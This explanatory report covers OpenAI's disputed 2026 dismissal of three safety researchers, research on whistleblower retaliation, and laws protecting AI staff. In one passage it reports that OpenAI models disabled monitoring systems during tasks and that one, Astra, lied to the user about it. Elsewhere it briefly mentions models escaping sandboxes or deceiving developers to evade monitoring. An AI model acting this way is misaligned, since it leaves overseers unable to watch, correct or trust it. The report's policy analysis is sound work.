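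*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation republished by Hindustan Times, reports that security staff then questioned several employees and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the chats were set to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

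### The allegations one by one

| Subject | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account | Agreed, disputed or undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with METR | Korbak says talking to METR was his job | It had not approved the use of Signal, which was not the only reason for the dismissals | Agreed: Korbak was the official contact. Disputed: whether he broke the rules. Undisclosed: which messages were at fault |
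| Sensitive material | All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside | They broke "clear policies", more than once | Disputed: whether they mishandled anything. Undisclosed: what it was and who received it |
| An executive's email | Wang opened a message by mistake, using access she had asked the company to remove | It had no problem with the access itself | Agreed: the access was not an offence. Undisclosed: whether OpenAI objects to anything else about the email |
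| The press leak | None of the three was the source | It has not publicly named a source | Undisclosed: whether OpenAI still suspects them |

Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and did not specify what he had said or when. He used Signal and the company's Slack, a workplace messaging service, to talk to Greenblatt, whom METR had hired to help with the investigation. He calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice". They protect secrets if someone steals a phone, but they also destroy the record that could have shown whether he leaked anything.

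In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak and colleagues say the company was developing its policies for the investigation as it went along. Even if OpenAI had a clear general rule about confidential information, its contact could have been unsure how to apply it to an unprecedented investigation. This was harder because Greenblatt was an authorised counterpart on the breach but an outsider on model design.

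Balesni was told in his exit call that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ. He acknowledges giving Greenblatt a version of his proposal, but says that he first removed company secrets and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it. He also says he talked to a board member and a senior executive about the proposal. Neither side has published written permission, if any exists.

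Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting, and says she asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year earlier. Her phone mixed the two inboxes together. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, by her account, told the executive within minutes. OpenAI commented that the access itself was not a problem, which makes her dismissal harder to understand unless the company objects to something it has not described.

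In its statement of 9 October, which Financial Express printed in full, OpenAI referred to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". The company told the broadcaster NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the mishandling of information went beyond work with an outside evaluator. The researchers had heard a rumour about a leaked board-level memo, but say nobody at OpenAI raised it with them.

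### The letter and OpenAI's answer

The three published their letter on 8 October. They did not ask for their jobs back, but made three recommendations.

They wanted OpenAI to keep Sam Altman's September promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and not to use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI replied that it was committed to admitting evaluators and was finalising the contracts.

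They also asked the company not to pursue developments that would make models harder to monitor, for as long as safety depended on monitoring. OpenAI agreed that this needed "an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". This is weaker than a promise to hold back, because it doesn't say what OpenAI would do if a rival refused. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* notes that OpenAI had disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems while carrying out tasks. In one of them, Astra reportedly lied to the user about having done so.

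Finally, the three asked OpenAI to reaffirm that staff could raise concerns inside and outside the company, and to explain clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it encouraged "highly critical" debate and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A research leader told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. But OpenAI's public reply did not include the rules the three had asked for. TheZvi points out that OpenAI would have expressed support whether or not it was sincere, so its actions are better evidence of its position.

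### Why outsiders cannot tell retaliation from discipline

Korbak believes he lost his job because he spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents, according to The Indian Express (2026). The circumstances fit that explanation, since the three had been central to the July petition, the METR investigation and the campaign to keep models monitorable, and OpenAI dismissed them together, without written reasons. But the circumstances also fit a genuine leak inquiry. The company had apparently lost valuable technical information, and some of its employees had disappearing messages in their chats with the man it suspected of passing it on.

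The explanations are hard to separate because the researchers' safety work also brought them into contact with outsiders. An employee who talks to evaluators has more chances to reveal a secret, and is also more likely to annoy managers by demanding more access for them. Both explanations could be partly true, since a company can discover a real breach and punish it more harshly because the employee has been a nuisance. The dismissals could also have been a mistake. Balesni said part of him hoped the cause was "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

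TheZvi found that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of the company's record. OpenAI's earlier misleading statements about exit agreements are a fair reason to doubt what it says, but they do not show what happened in September 2026.

OpenAI may have good reasons to say little in public. Details could invade the three researchers' privacy, expose the company to a lawsuit or help the real leaker. These are less convincing reasons to withhold an explanation from the researchers themselves. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to them with its specific concerns. OpenAI said it did not think "a back and forth would be productive".

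### Why a fair dismissal can still silence colleagues

Even if OpenAI was right that each of the three seriously broke a reasonable rule, their colleagues still do not know which conduct broke it. If they knew that the offence was sending a design document over Signal, they could avoid doing that and keep talking to METR. Without that knowledge, a cautious employee will also avoid similar things that are permitted, such as sending a redacted draft to an evaluator or asking one for advice. An employee who makes a mistake can lose their job and any unvested shares, while most of the benefit of a frank conversation goes to other people.

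Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. His account is second-hand and he has a grievance, but he is also one of the people they would be most likely to tell. TheZvi noticed that current staff made no public comment on the dismissals. They may have been afraid, agreed with the company, or known too little to comment. Before his dismissal, Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. OpenAI employees who remember that post now have a reason to hesitate before writing a similar one, whatever the real cause of his dismissal.

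### What evidence would settle it

The quickest way to clarify the dismissals would be for OpenAI to send each researcher a letter stating the date of the alleged breach, the rule and the information involved. The researcher could then answer each point and choose whether to publish the letter, which would deal with the privacy problem. If the company had invented its reasons, putting them in writing would be risky, because documents or witnesses might contradict them. But lawyers might advise even an honest company against it, so a refusal would be only weak evidence of retaliation.

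An independent investigator could examine material that OpenAI cannot publish. A credible investigator would need access to the security team's files, freedom to interview the three dismissed employees and their managers, and permission to publish at least a conclusion. OpenAI's board could hire a law firm to do this. But the company never published a full report of the 2024 investigation into Altman, so many people would want to know the terms in advance.

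Comparing similar breaches would test whether the punishment was consistent. In an invented example, a company finds that 100 employees, ten of them known critics of the company, have discussed work with outsiders on an unapproved app. It dismisses three people, all critics. If it had chosen the three without regard to their views, the chance that all would be critics would have been 10/100 × 9/99 × 8/98, or about 1 in 1,350. But if only 12 employees had used the app this way, and ten were critics because critics dealt with outsiders most, the chance would have been 10/12 × 9/11 × 8/10, or about 55%, and the pattern would be no reason for suspicion.

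Outsiders do not know how many OpenAI employees used Signal for work or what happened to the others questioned in the inquiry. A fair comparison would also have to consider what each person shared, since a message arranging a meeting differs from one describing an unreleased model.

In a similar but not very informative earlier case, OpenAI dismissed the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for alleged leaks. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, could not establish what information was involved. Aschenbrenner says the real reason for his dismissal was that he took security concerns to the board. He also says OpenAI told him exactly which action he was fired for. TheZvi thinks this explanation made the company look worse, which may have taught it to say less.

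### The executive who opposed adult content

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotic content on ChatGPT. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague. She called the accusation "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

OpenAI gave a much more specific reason in this case than it did in October, but outsiders still could not tell who was right. They would have needed to know who complained and when, what the evidence was, and how the company had treated other people accused of the same thing. A complaint made before she objected to the adult content would be hard to explain as a response to her objection. One that first appeared afterwards would be more suspicious, though it could still be true. Publishing the reason could also damage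 her reputation, even if the accusation was false.

News of the dismissal came out in February, in the same week as several protest resignations from AI companies. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) described a pattern of safety staff leaving over ethical concerns. This fairly described some of the resignations, but a disputed dismissal cannot count as another example until someone establishes why it happened.

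### Questions from lawmakers and a lawsuit from California

Karl Koch, the founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the October dismissals showed why self-regulation was dangerous. The argument does not depend on the researchers being innocent, because OpenAI investigated the case, decided it and chose what the public would learn.

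The twenty House Democrats who wrote to Altman on 29 October asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. According to Constantin, the letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. No reply from OpenAI is publicly known.

The lawmakers also cited a *New York Times* report that, months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees told executives OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, OpenAI had recently seen the harm that can follow from overruling its safety staff.

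On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Bonta cited 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and criticised a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI disputes the allegations, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. The case mainly concerns how the company contained its experimental models, but it could bring out internal documents about the dismissals if a court considers them relevant to the claims about culture.

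### The agreements with outside evaluators

OpenAI also announced on 16 November that it had signed agreements with four evaluators.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase; a second assessment, of monitoring, agreed only in preliminary form |
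| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI therefore kept its promise to sign contracts, but not Altman's promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack and only two seemed able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI said there were no standards yet for such assessments and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent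 at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the evaluators investigate.

That criticism is mostly fair, though the evaluators have some independence. METR can set its own priorities within the training run. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements as valuable and voluntary but says they fall short of the September pledge.

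The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to limit METR's access. The agreements are narrow, which is consistent with that fear, but the disagreement over access began before the dismissals. During the Hugging Face investigation, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little.

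### What clear rules would have to specify

Both of them had a point. An evaluator that sees only what a company selects can miss the problems it was asked to find. But a competitor could use the details of an architecture to build a similar model, and each additional person who knows them could leak them. OpenAI also had reason to worry about its own staff. On 13 October the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, whom it charged with hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. He has no known connection to the three researchers. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* reports that employees had long complained that too many people could see the technical details of projects they did not work on.

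The conflict is worst for architecture, because a model's design partly determines whether anyone can read its reasoning. Anthropic has given METR much broader access than OpenAI has, including office space and internal systems, and tells employees to share information with METR. But it excludes several categories of information, including model architectures. This exception protects the most valuable secrets and gives staff a rule they can follow, though it may also keep METR from learning early about a design that would make monitoring harder.

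Rules for staff who work with evaluators would have to answer at least these questions:

1. Who may talk to the evaluator, and about which projects?
2. What may they share? The rules should include borderline examples, such as a proposal about model design with the secrets removed.
3. Which channels must they use, and how long must they keep the messages? An archive lets the company look for leaks and lets employees prove what they sent.
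4. Who decides unclear cases, and how quickly? In an emergency, staff may need an answer within hours.
5. What if the same outsider has two roles, as Greenblatt did?
6. How does the company treat an honest first mistake, and what is serious enough for dismissal?
7. Can staff speak to an evaluator without their managers finding out?

A company should also not apply a new rule to conversations held before the rule existed. The three say OpenAI dismissed them for conduct that had been normal a month earlier.

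OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, publication and disputes. Under its terms, Apollo cannot publish something an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This requirement sensibly guards against publishing one person's misunderstanding as a fact about the company. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so.

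The terms are much less helpful to an employee who wants to speak in confidence. If someone OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who suspects a manager has hidden a failed test would therefore have to let the company know before explaining the problem. Wang has said she worries that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". OpenAI could reduce that fear and still control its secrets by letting any employee talk privately to the evaluators, who already work under confidentiality terms. It would also require the evaluators to find other evidence before they publish.

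## What happened to whistleblowers in thirty earlier cases

Outsiders cannot yet tell whether OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October 2026 for mishandling information or for their views on safety. Older cases are easier to judge because journalists, and sometimes courts, have had years to examine them. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined 30 whistleblowers from 15 industries, in cases from 1978 to 2020, to help governments design an office that would receive reports about AI companies. More than half of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation.

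### How the study worked

Ethan Beri of the University of Oxford and Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND drew their cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. They took only names from Wikipedia, and got their facts from interviews, newspapers and academic work. Each case typically took between 90 minutes and three hours to research, and has 58 fields in the dataset.

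Motives were hard to establish because whistleblowers have an obvious reason to say they acted on principle. Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case and considered what the whistleblower stood to gain. They also looked at colleagues who had known about the wrongdoing and kept quiet. When the evidence was thin, they recorded the motive as unclear.

Many of the results are ranges because some cases were unclear. Seventeen people definitely suffered retaliation and three cases were uncertain, so the true number is between 17 and 20, or 57–67%.

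| Finding | Yes | Unclear | Share of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation they reported | 27 | 1 | 90–93% |
| Had a moral motive | 26 | 4 | At least 87% |
| Had a financial motive | 8 | 0 | 27% |
| Had a grudge as a motive | 10 | 9 | At least 33% |
| Had to overcome a fear of retaliation | 13 | 12 | 43–83% |
| Doubted that anyone would act on the report | 12 | 13 | 40–83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 17 | 3 | 57–67% |
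| Suffered damage to their career | 13 | 4 | 43–57% |
| Sought anonymity | 4 | Not given | 13% |

These ranges allow for missing information but not for the small sample. If 17 people in a random sample of 30 had suffered retaliation, the 95% confidence interval for the whole group would run from about 39% to 73%.

The most common forms of retaliation were harassment (27–37% of cases) and unfair dismissal (20–30%). Four whistleblowers received death threats, and three of them worked for private companies. But whistleblowing helped the careers of 17–30% of the whistleblowers, including Erin Brockovich, who exposed the energy company Pacific Gas and Electric and received $2.5 million from the settlement.

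### What the sample leaves out

Beri and Baker included only reports that had some effect, so their study cannot show how often whistleblowing works. It also cannot show how people who report differ from people who don't, though the information about colleagues who stayed silent helps a little.

The sample also consists of well-known cases. It probably understates how often whistleblowers stay anonymous, because a story with a named hero is more likely to become famous. The effect on the retaliation figure is harder to guess. A dismissal makes a better story, which would raise the figure, but fame may also protect people from their employers. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Who Blows the Whistle?* warns that both the losses and the rewards in high-profile cases are exceptional.

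Two earlier studies that Beri and Baker cite chose their cases differently. Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017), in *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, used notes on 868 people who had raised a concern at work and phoned a British advice line in 2009 or 2010. People rarely phone an advice line when their manager has already fixed the problem, so this sample overrepresents unsuccessful attempts. Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, interviewed 26 people who had helped the US government win fraud settlements from drug companies. All of them had succeeded and received money.

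### From managers to outsiders

Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. Beri and Baker note that Vandekerckhove and Phillips found the same shift towards outsiders, and take this as a sign that their own sample is not too unusual.

The two studies agree on the direction but differ on the starting point. Only 8.6% of the British callers went outside first. The share rose to 24% at the second attempt, 36% at the third and 50% at the fourth, when only 22 people were left. In the pharmaceutical study, 18 of the 22 company insiders had first tried to fix the problem internally. The starting points probably differ because people who go straight to a newspaper or a government agency are more likely to become famous, so the British figures are a better guide to what an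 ordinary employee does.

Of the British callers who first told their line manager, 11% thought that the wrongdoing had stopped or that a serious investigation had begun. The figure was 53% for those who first told a regulator, but that group had only 19 people, and both percentages are based on the callers' own impressions.

Vandekerckhove and Phillips also noticed that confidential hotlines may not hide who made a report. Of the 66 callers whose last report went to a specialist channel, such as a hotline or the audit department, only 12 had gone straight there. Most of the rest had already told a manager, who could easily guess who made the later report. Courts at first kept the pharmaceutical whistleblowers' lawsuits secret, but some were obvious suspects because they had complained earlier. OpenAI's policy of encouraging staff to discuss safety concerns with colleagues first could also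 make those who later report confidentially easier to identify.

### How common retaliation is

The advice line's notes include managers' responses to 331 of the 868 callers. About 93% of those responses were some form of retaliation, and 29% were dismissals. If none of the other callers suffered retaliation, the rate for the whole group was about 35%. In the pharmaceutical study, 82% of insiders said their company had pressured them, but that figure counts offers of money or promotion for keeping quiet as pressure.

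All three samples leave out employees whose managers listened and solved the problem, because those employees had no reason to phone an advice line or sue, and did not become famous. The retaliation rate among everyone who raises a concern is therefore probably much lower than any of these figures. The figures are more relevant to someone whose first attempt has failed and who is considering going further.

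### Why people reported

Some whistleblowers had other motives as well as moral ones. Beri and Baker could be sure that morality was the only motive in just 7% of cases, though the true share could be as high as 37%. At least a third of the whistleblowers had a grudge. A resentful employee can still be right, so a company that dismisses a report because the employee is resentful may miss a real danger.

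The 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers most often mentioned integrity (11 people), followed by justice and public safety (seven each). Five were afraid of being blamed if the fraud came out. All 26 denied acting for the money, although the law entitled them to a share of what the government recovered. Beri and Baker find this striking, and it fits their own results. But Kesselheim and colleagues warned that people may give interviewers the answer that sounds best. The denials are easier to believe because only six of the 26 set out to use the law that paid them. The others turned to it after seeing a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or because family or friends encouraged them to sue.

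### Cases from AI and technology companies

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has published a collection of technology industry cases, which it chose from more than 70. The collection covers six named people and 16 anonymous disclosures.

| Person | Company | Concern | What followed, according to AIWI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru | Google | The company blocked research on the risks of language models | Changes to Google's AI ethics work; an inquiry from Congress |
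| Frances Haugen | Facebook | The company knew its products caused harm and hid it | Influence on online safety laws in the EU and the UK |
| Shane Jones | Microsoft | An image generator produced violent and sexual pictures | New safety features |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Exit agreements that silenced former staff | Influence on a California law and a federal bill |
| Lukasz Krupski | Tesla | Unsafe practices and driver-assistance software | A contribution to the recall of two million vehicles |
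| Jack Poulson | Google | A censored search engine for China | A contribution to the end of the project |

When AIWI announced the collection in April 2026, it said that every case had led to some form of company-level change. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because AIWI counts increased public or regulatory scrutiny as an impact on its findings page, and almost anyone who makes the news attracts some scrutiny. AIWI also did not ask the companies for their side. It chose cases that people had heard of, so an engineer who complained about an unsafe model in 2022 and whose complaint changed nothing would probably not be included.

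Some of the influence AIWI attributes to whistleblowers is also doubtful. AIWI says Haugen's testimony directly shaped the EU's Digital Services Act, but the European Commission had proposed that law in December 2020, the year before Haugen went public. AIWI acknowledges that nobody knows how directly Kokotajlo's case influenced legislation.

Three of the six people founded organisations that work to hold AI companies to account, and Jones still works at Microsoft. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but remains unemployed.

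The 16 anonymous disclosures, all made between March 2025 and February 2026, support Beri and Baker's suspicion that their own sample understates how common anonymity is. According to AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, eight people told journalists in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days, and METR corroborated their account. In another case, a Meta employee revealed an internal policy that let chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta revised the policy, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies.

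AIWI defines these cases broadly. One is about delays in building data centres, and another had sources who included senior Pentagon officials. Anonymity also has limits. One of the 16 disclosures was that OpenAI had built a version of ChatGPT that compared news stories with internal messages and documents to identify which employees had access to leaked information.

### What carries over to AI staff

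Some of this evidence probably applies to AI companies. Insiders made nearly all the reports in Beri and Baker's sample, and few outsiders can see an unreleased AI model. Whistleblowers in many industries also doubted that anyone would act on their reports. A law against retaliation doesn't address that doubt, which a company or regulator can reduce only by visibly acting on reports.

AI staff may find it harder to stay on good terms with others in their profession. Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as tight-knit, and the social consequences of reporting had deterred 47–77% of the whistleblowers they studied. Only two of the 22 pharmaceutical insiders still worked in that industry after their cases ended.

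Timing is an important difference between these cases and concerns about AI. In 80% of Beri and Baker's cases, the wrongdoing was ongoing and typically lasted about three years, so people could try a manager, then an executive, then a regulator. The pharmaceutical cases took an average of 4.9 years from filing to closure. An employee worried about a model due for release next week has time for perhaps one attempt to raise the concern.

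The kind of harm matters even more. Fraud and safety violations were the most common wrongdoing in Beri and Baker's sample, and all the pharmaceutical cases involved fraud. In these cases, an investigator can compare what the organisation did with what the law required. Many warnings from AI staff, such as Jacob Coxon's, are about a future disaster that the law allows companies to risk, so an official who agreed with the warning might still have no rule to enforce.

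### Rewards paid from penalties

Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of any penalty that results from their report. They base this on the Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the sanctions it collects if these exceed $1 million, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They suggest that AI whistleblowers might need a larger share, because they may give up very well-paid careers.

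Beri and Baker's 30 cases provide little evidence on whether rewards would work, since only four of the whistleblowers used a legal route that could have paid them. There is better evidence in a review of experiments they cite, which found that rewards make people more likely to report. Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, studied lawsuits over fraud against Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. He estimated that $1.9 billion in settlements had deterred enough fraud to save nearly $19 billion.

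Rewards can also offset some of whistleblowers' losses. The pharmaceutical whistleblowers received a median of $3 million after tax and legal fees, but most thought this was small compared with the time they had spent and the damage to their careers.

A common objection to rewards is that they attract false reports. Beri and Baker answer that these do little harm as long as the office rarely penalises an innocent company. That is reasonable for fraud, where investigators can check the records, but less convincing for predictions. Nobody can quickly check a claim that a model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and paying for such claims would encourage people to exaggerate. Money might also weaken people's moral reasons for reporting, and Beri and Baker acknowledge that experiments on this have had conflicting results.

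The main difficulty is that the whistleblower's reward is a share of the penalty, so there is no reward if there is no penalty. Beri and Baker designed their scheme to enforce AI regulations, and it suits some of them well. Smuggling AI chips to China, for example, is a plain breach of export controls that someone could report. But an engineer who reports a lawful test as reckless would earn nothing, even if the test ended in the disaster they had feared.

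Small penalties have a similar effect. California's law on frontier AI allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so a 30% share of one penalty would be at most $300,000. The engineer in the invented case at the start had twice that in unvested shares. Under the SEC's threshold, which requires penalties of more than $1 million, a single violation would earn no reward.

A government could instead pay fixed rewards from its own budget. In October 2026 the US Department of Justice began offering $10,000 to $30,000 for tips about fraud in health care and government benefits, paid when prosecutors bring charges, according to A&O Shearman's *DOJ Launches Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program Offering Up-Front Rewards At Charging Stage* (2026). Whistleblowers do not have to wait several years for the money, and the amount does not depend on the size of a fine. But the tip must still concern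 a crime, and $30,000 would do little to persuade a frontier researcher to come forward.

Rewards would become more useful if the law required companies to disclose problems such as failed safety tests. An employee who showed that a company had hidden one would then be reporting a violation that a regulator could check and punish. An employee who thought the company had disclosed a risk honestly but should not have taken it would still get no reward. Protection from dismissal would help that employee more, because a law can protect anyone who reasonably believes there is a danger, even if no regulator has proved that the company broke a rule. The main federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers takes this approach and, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, offers no large reward.

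## Whistleblower laws and bills that cover AI employees

The engineer in the invented case thinks a model could reach the internet through a relay server during Thursday's test. Whether the law forbids the company from retaliating depends on where the engineer works, what the engineer believes and who hears about the concern.

No general federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers in the US. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that federal protection usually covers reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and that AI safety warnings generally don't qualify. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* says staff of listed companies may be able to report securities fraud under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company went public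 in November 2026. It would help the engineer only if the employer was listed and had misled investors, for instance about how well it isolates its tests.

State and European laws offer more protection, and a bill in Congress would too. Each row of the table describes an engineer who works somewhere the law applies.

| Law | Does it cover the engineer? | What the engineer must reasonably believe | Who may hear the report | Remedies after dismissal |
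|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's general statute | Yes, as an employee | The company is breaking a law or regulation | A manager, a colleague who can investigate, any government agency | The job back, lost pay, damages, a penalty of up to $10,000, legal fees |
| California's SB 53 | Probably, because the engineer tests for dangerous abilities | The company is creating a catastrophic risk or breaking SB 53 | A manager, another covered employee who can investigate, the state attorney general, a federal authority | Legal fees and temporary court orders; it lists no damages |
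| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Yes, along with former employees and individual contractors | The company is breaking the law or endangering public health or safety | A supervisor; a public body, normally after the employer | The job back, lost pay, a penalty of up to $10,000, sometimes punitive damages |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes, along with contractors, former staff and job applicants | The company has broken the AI Act or another listed EU law, or very probably will | An internal channel, a public authority, in some cases the public | Full compensation, under each country's own rules |
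| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a federal bill) | Yes, along with former employees and contractors | The company is breaking federal law, mishandling a serious danger or leaving a model open to theft | A manager, a colleague who can act, a regulator, law enforcement, Congress | The job back, double back pay, damages, legal fees |

### What California protects

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of a law or regulation, even if they turn out to be wrong. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity.

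No law specifies how a company must build a sandbox, so the engineer has to find another rule that the relay breaks. One possibility is SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, which has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If the company has committed in its framework to running hacking tests without an internet connection, the relay may break that commitment and therefore the law. Any employee could report this under the general statute. The engineer would benefit from reading the framework before writing to anyone.

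SB 53 also has its own whistleblower terms, which protect some warnings about lawful conduct. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two tiers. All employees are protected when they report a breach of SB 53, but only "covered employees" are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*.

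LawAI considers the scope of "covered employee" ambiguous. The engineer who prepares tests of a model's hacking ability is fairly clearly assessing risk. The colleague who maintains the relay may understand its weakness much better, but it is doubtful whether that person is "responsible" for this kind of risk. This part of the law probably would not have protected Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts protected employees and contractors in general, but late changes narrowed the group.

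A covered employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as by helping to make a biological weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's control.

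An escape through the relay fits the last of these, but it might not cause enough damage. The engineer and the manager both expected an escape to cause about $40 million of damage, a twenty-fifth of the threshold. The engineer could answer that some escapes would be far worse. If one escape in 100 would cause more than $1 billion of damage, and the chance of an escape is one in 20, the chance of a catastrophe on Thursday is one in 2,000. SB 53 does not specify whether a risk of that size is "material". An engineer can't be expected to settle that in three days, and a cautious one would assume it is not.

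SB 53 also requires the same large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and quarterly summaries of reports and its responses to officers and directors. An officer or director accused in a report does not receive the summary of it. The monthly updates would help staff at OpenAI, whose published policy sets no deadline for responding to safety concerns. But if a report is about a test planned for later that week, the first update could arrive weeks after the test.

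The standard for using the reporting channel is lower than the standard for protection from retaliation. According to the digest of the California Legislature's *SB 53*, an employee may use the channel with a good-faith, or honest, belief. The ban on retaliation requires "reasonable cause", so the belief must also make sense to someone else who knows the same facts. An honest employee who badly misreads the evidence could therefore use the channel properly and still lose a retaliation case.

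Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the law's protections for whistleblowers are not good enough as written, but that the state could improve them by interpreting them broadly, for example by treating anyone whose work affects a model's safety as responsible for addressing risk. That would help, but a court could reject the attorney general's interpretation, and employees would learn whether they were covered only after losing their jobs.

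### New York's broader law and its call for reports

If the engineer worked in New York, the size of the possible disaster would matter less. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the company is not breaking any law. Sayidali and colleagues identify New York as the exception among the states in this. Employees must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, unless the danger is imminent and serious. The engineer has already done this by talking to the manager.

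The engineer would still have to explain why the relay endangers the public, because expensive damage to other companies' computers is not obviously a danger to health or safety. A report that gave reasons to think the model might disable a hospital's systems would have a much better chance.

The state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large AI developers to disclose their safety measures and promptly report security and safety incidents, and the attorney general can sue those that do not. The act has no whistleblower protection of its own, but it will make more corporate misconduct illegal, and section 740 protects reports of illegal conduct regardless of how dangerous it is. An employee who discloses that managers are hiding a reportable incident will then need only a reasonable belief that this violates the act to be protected.

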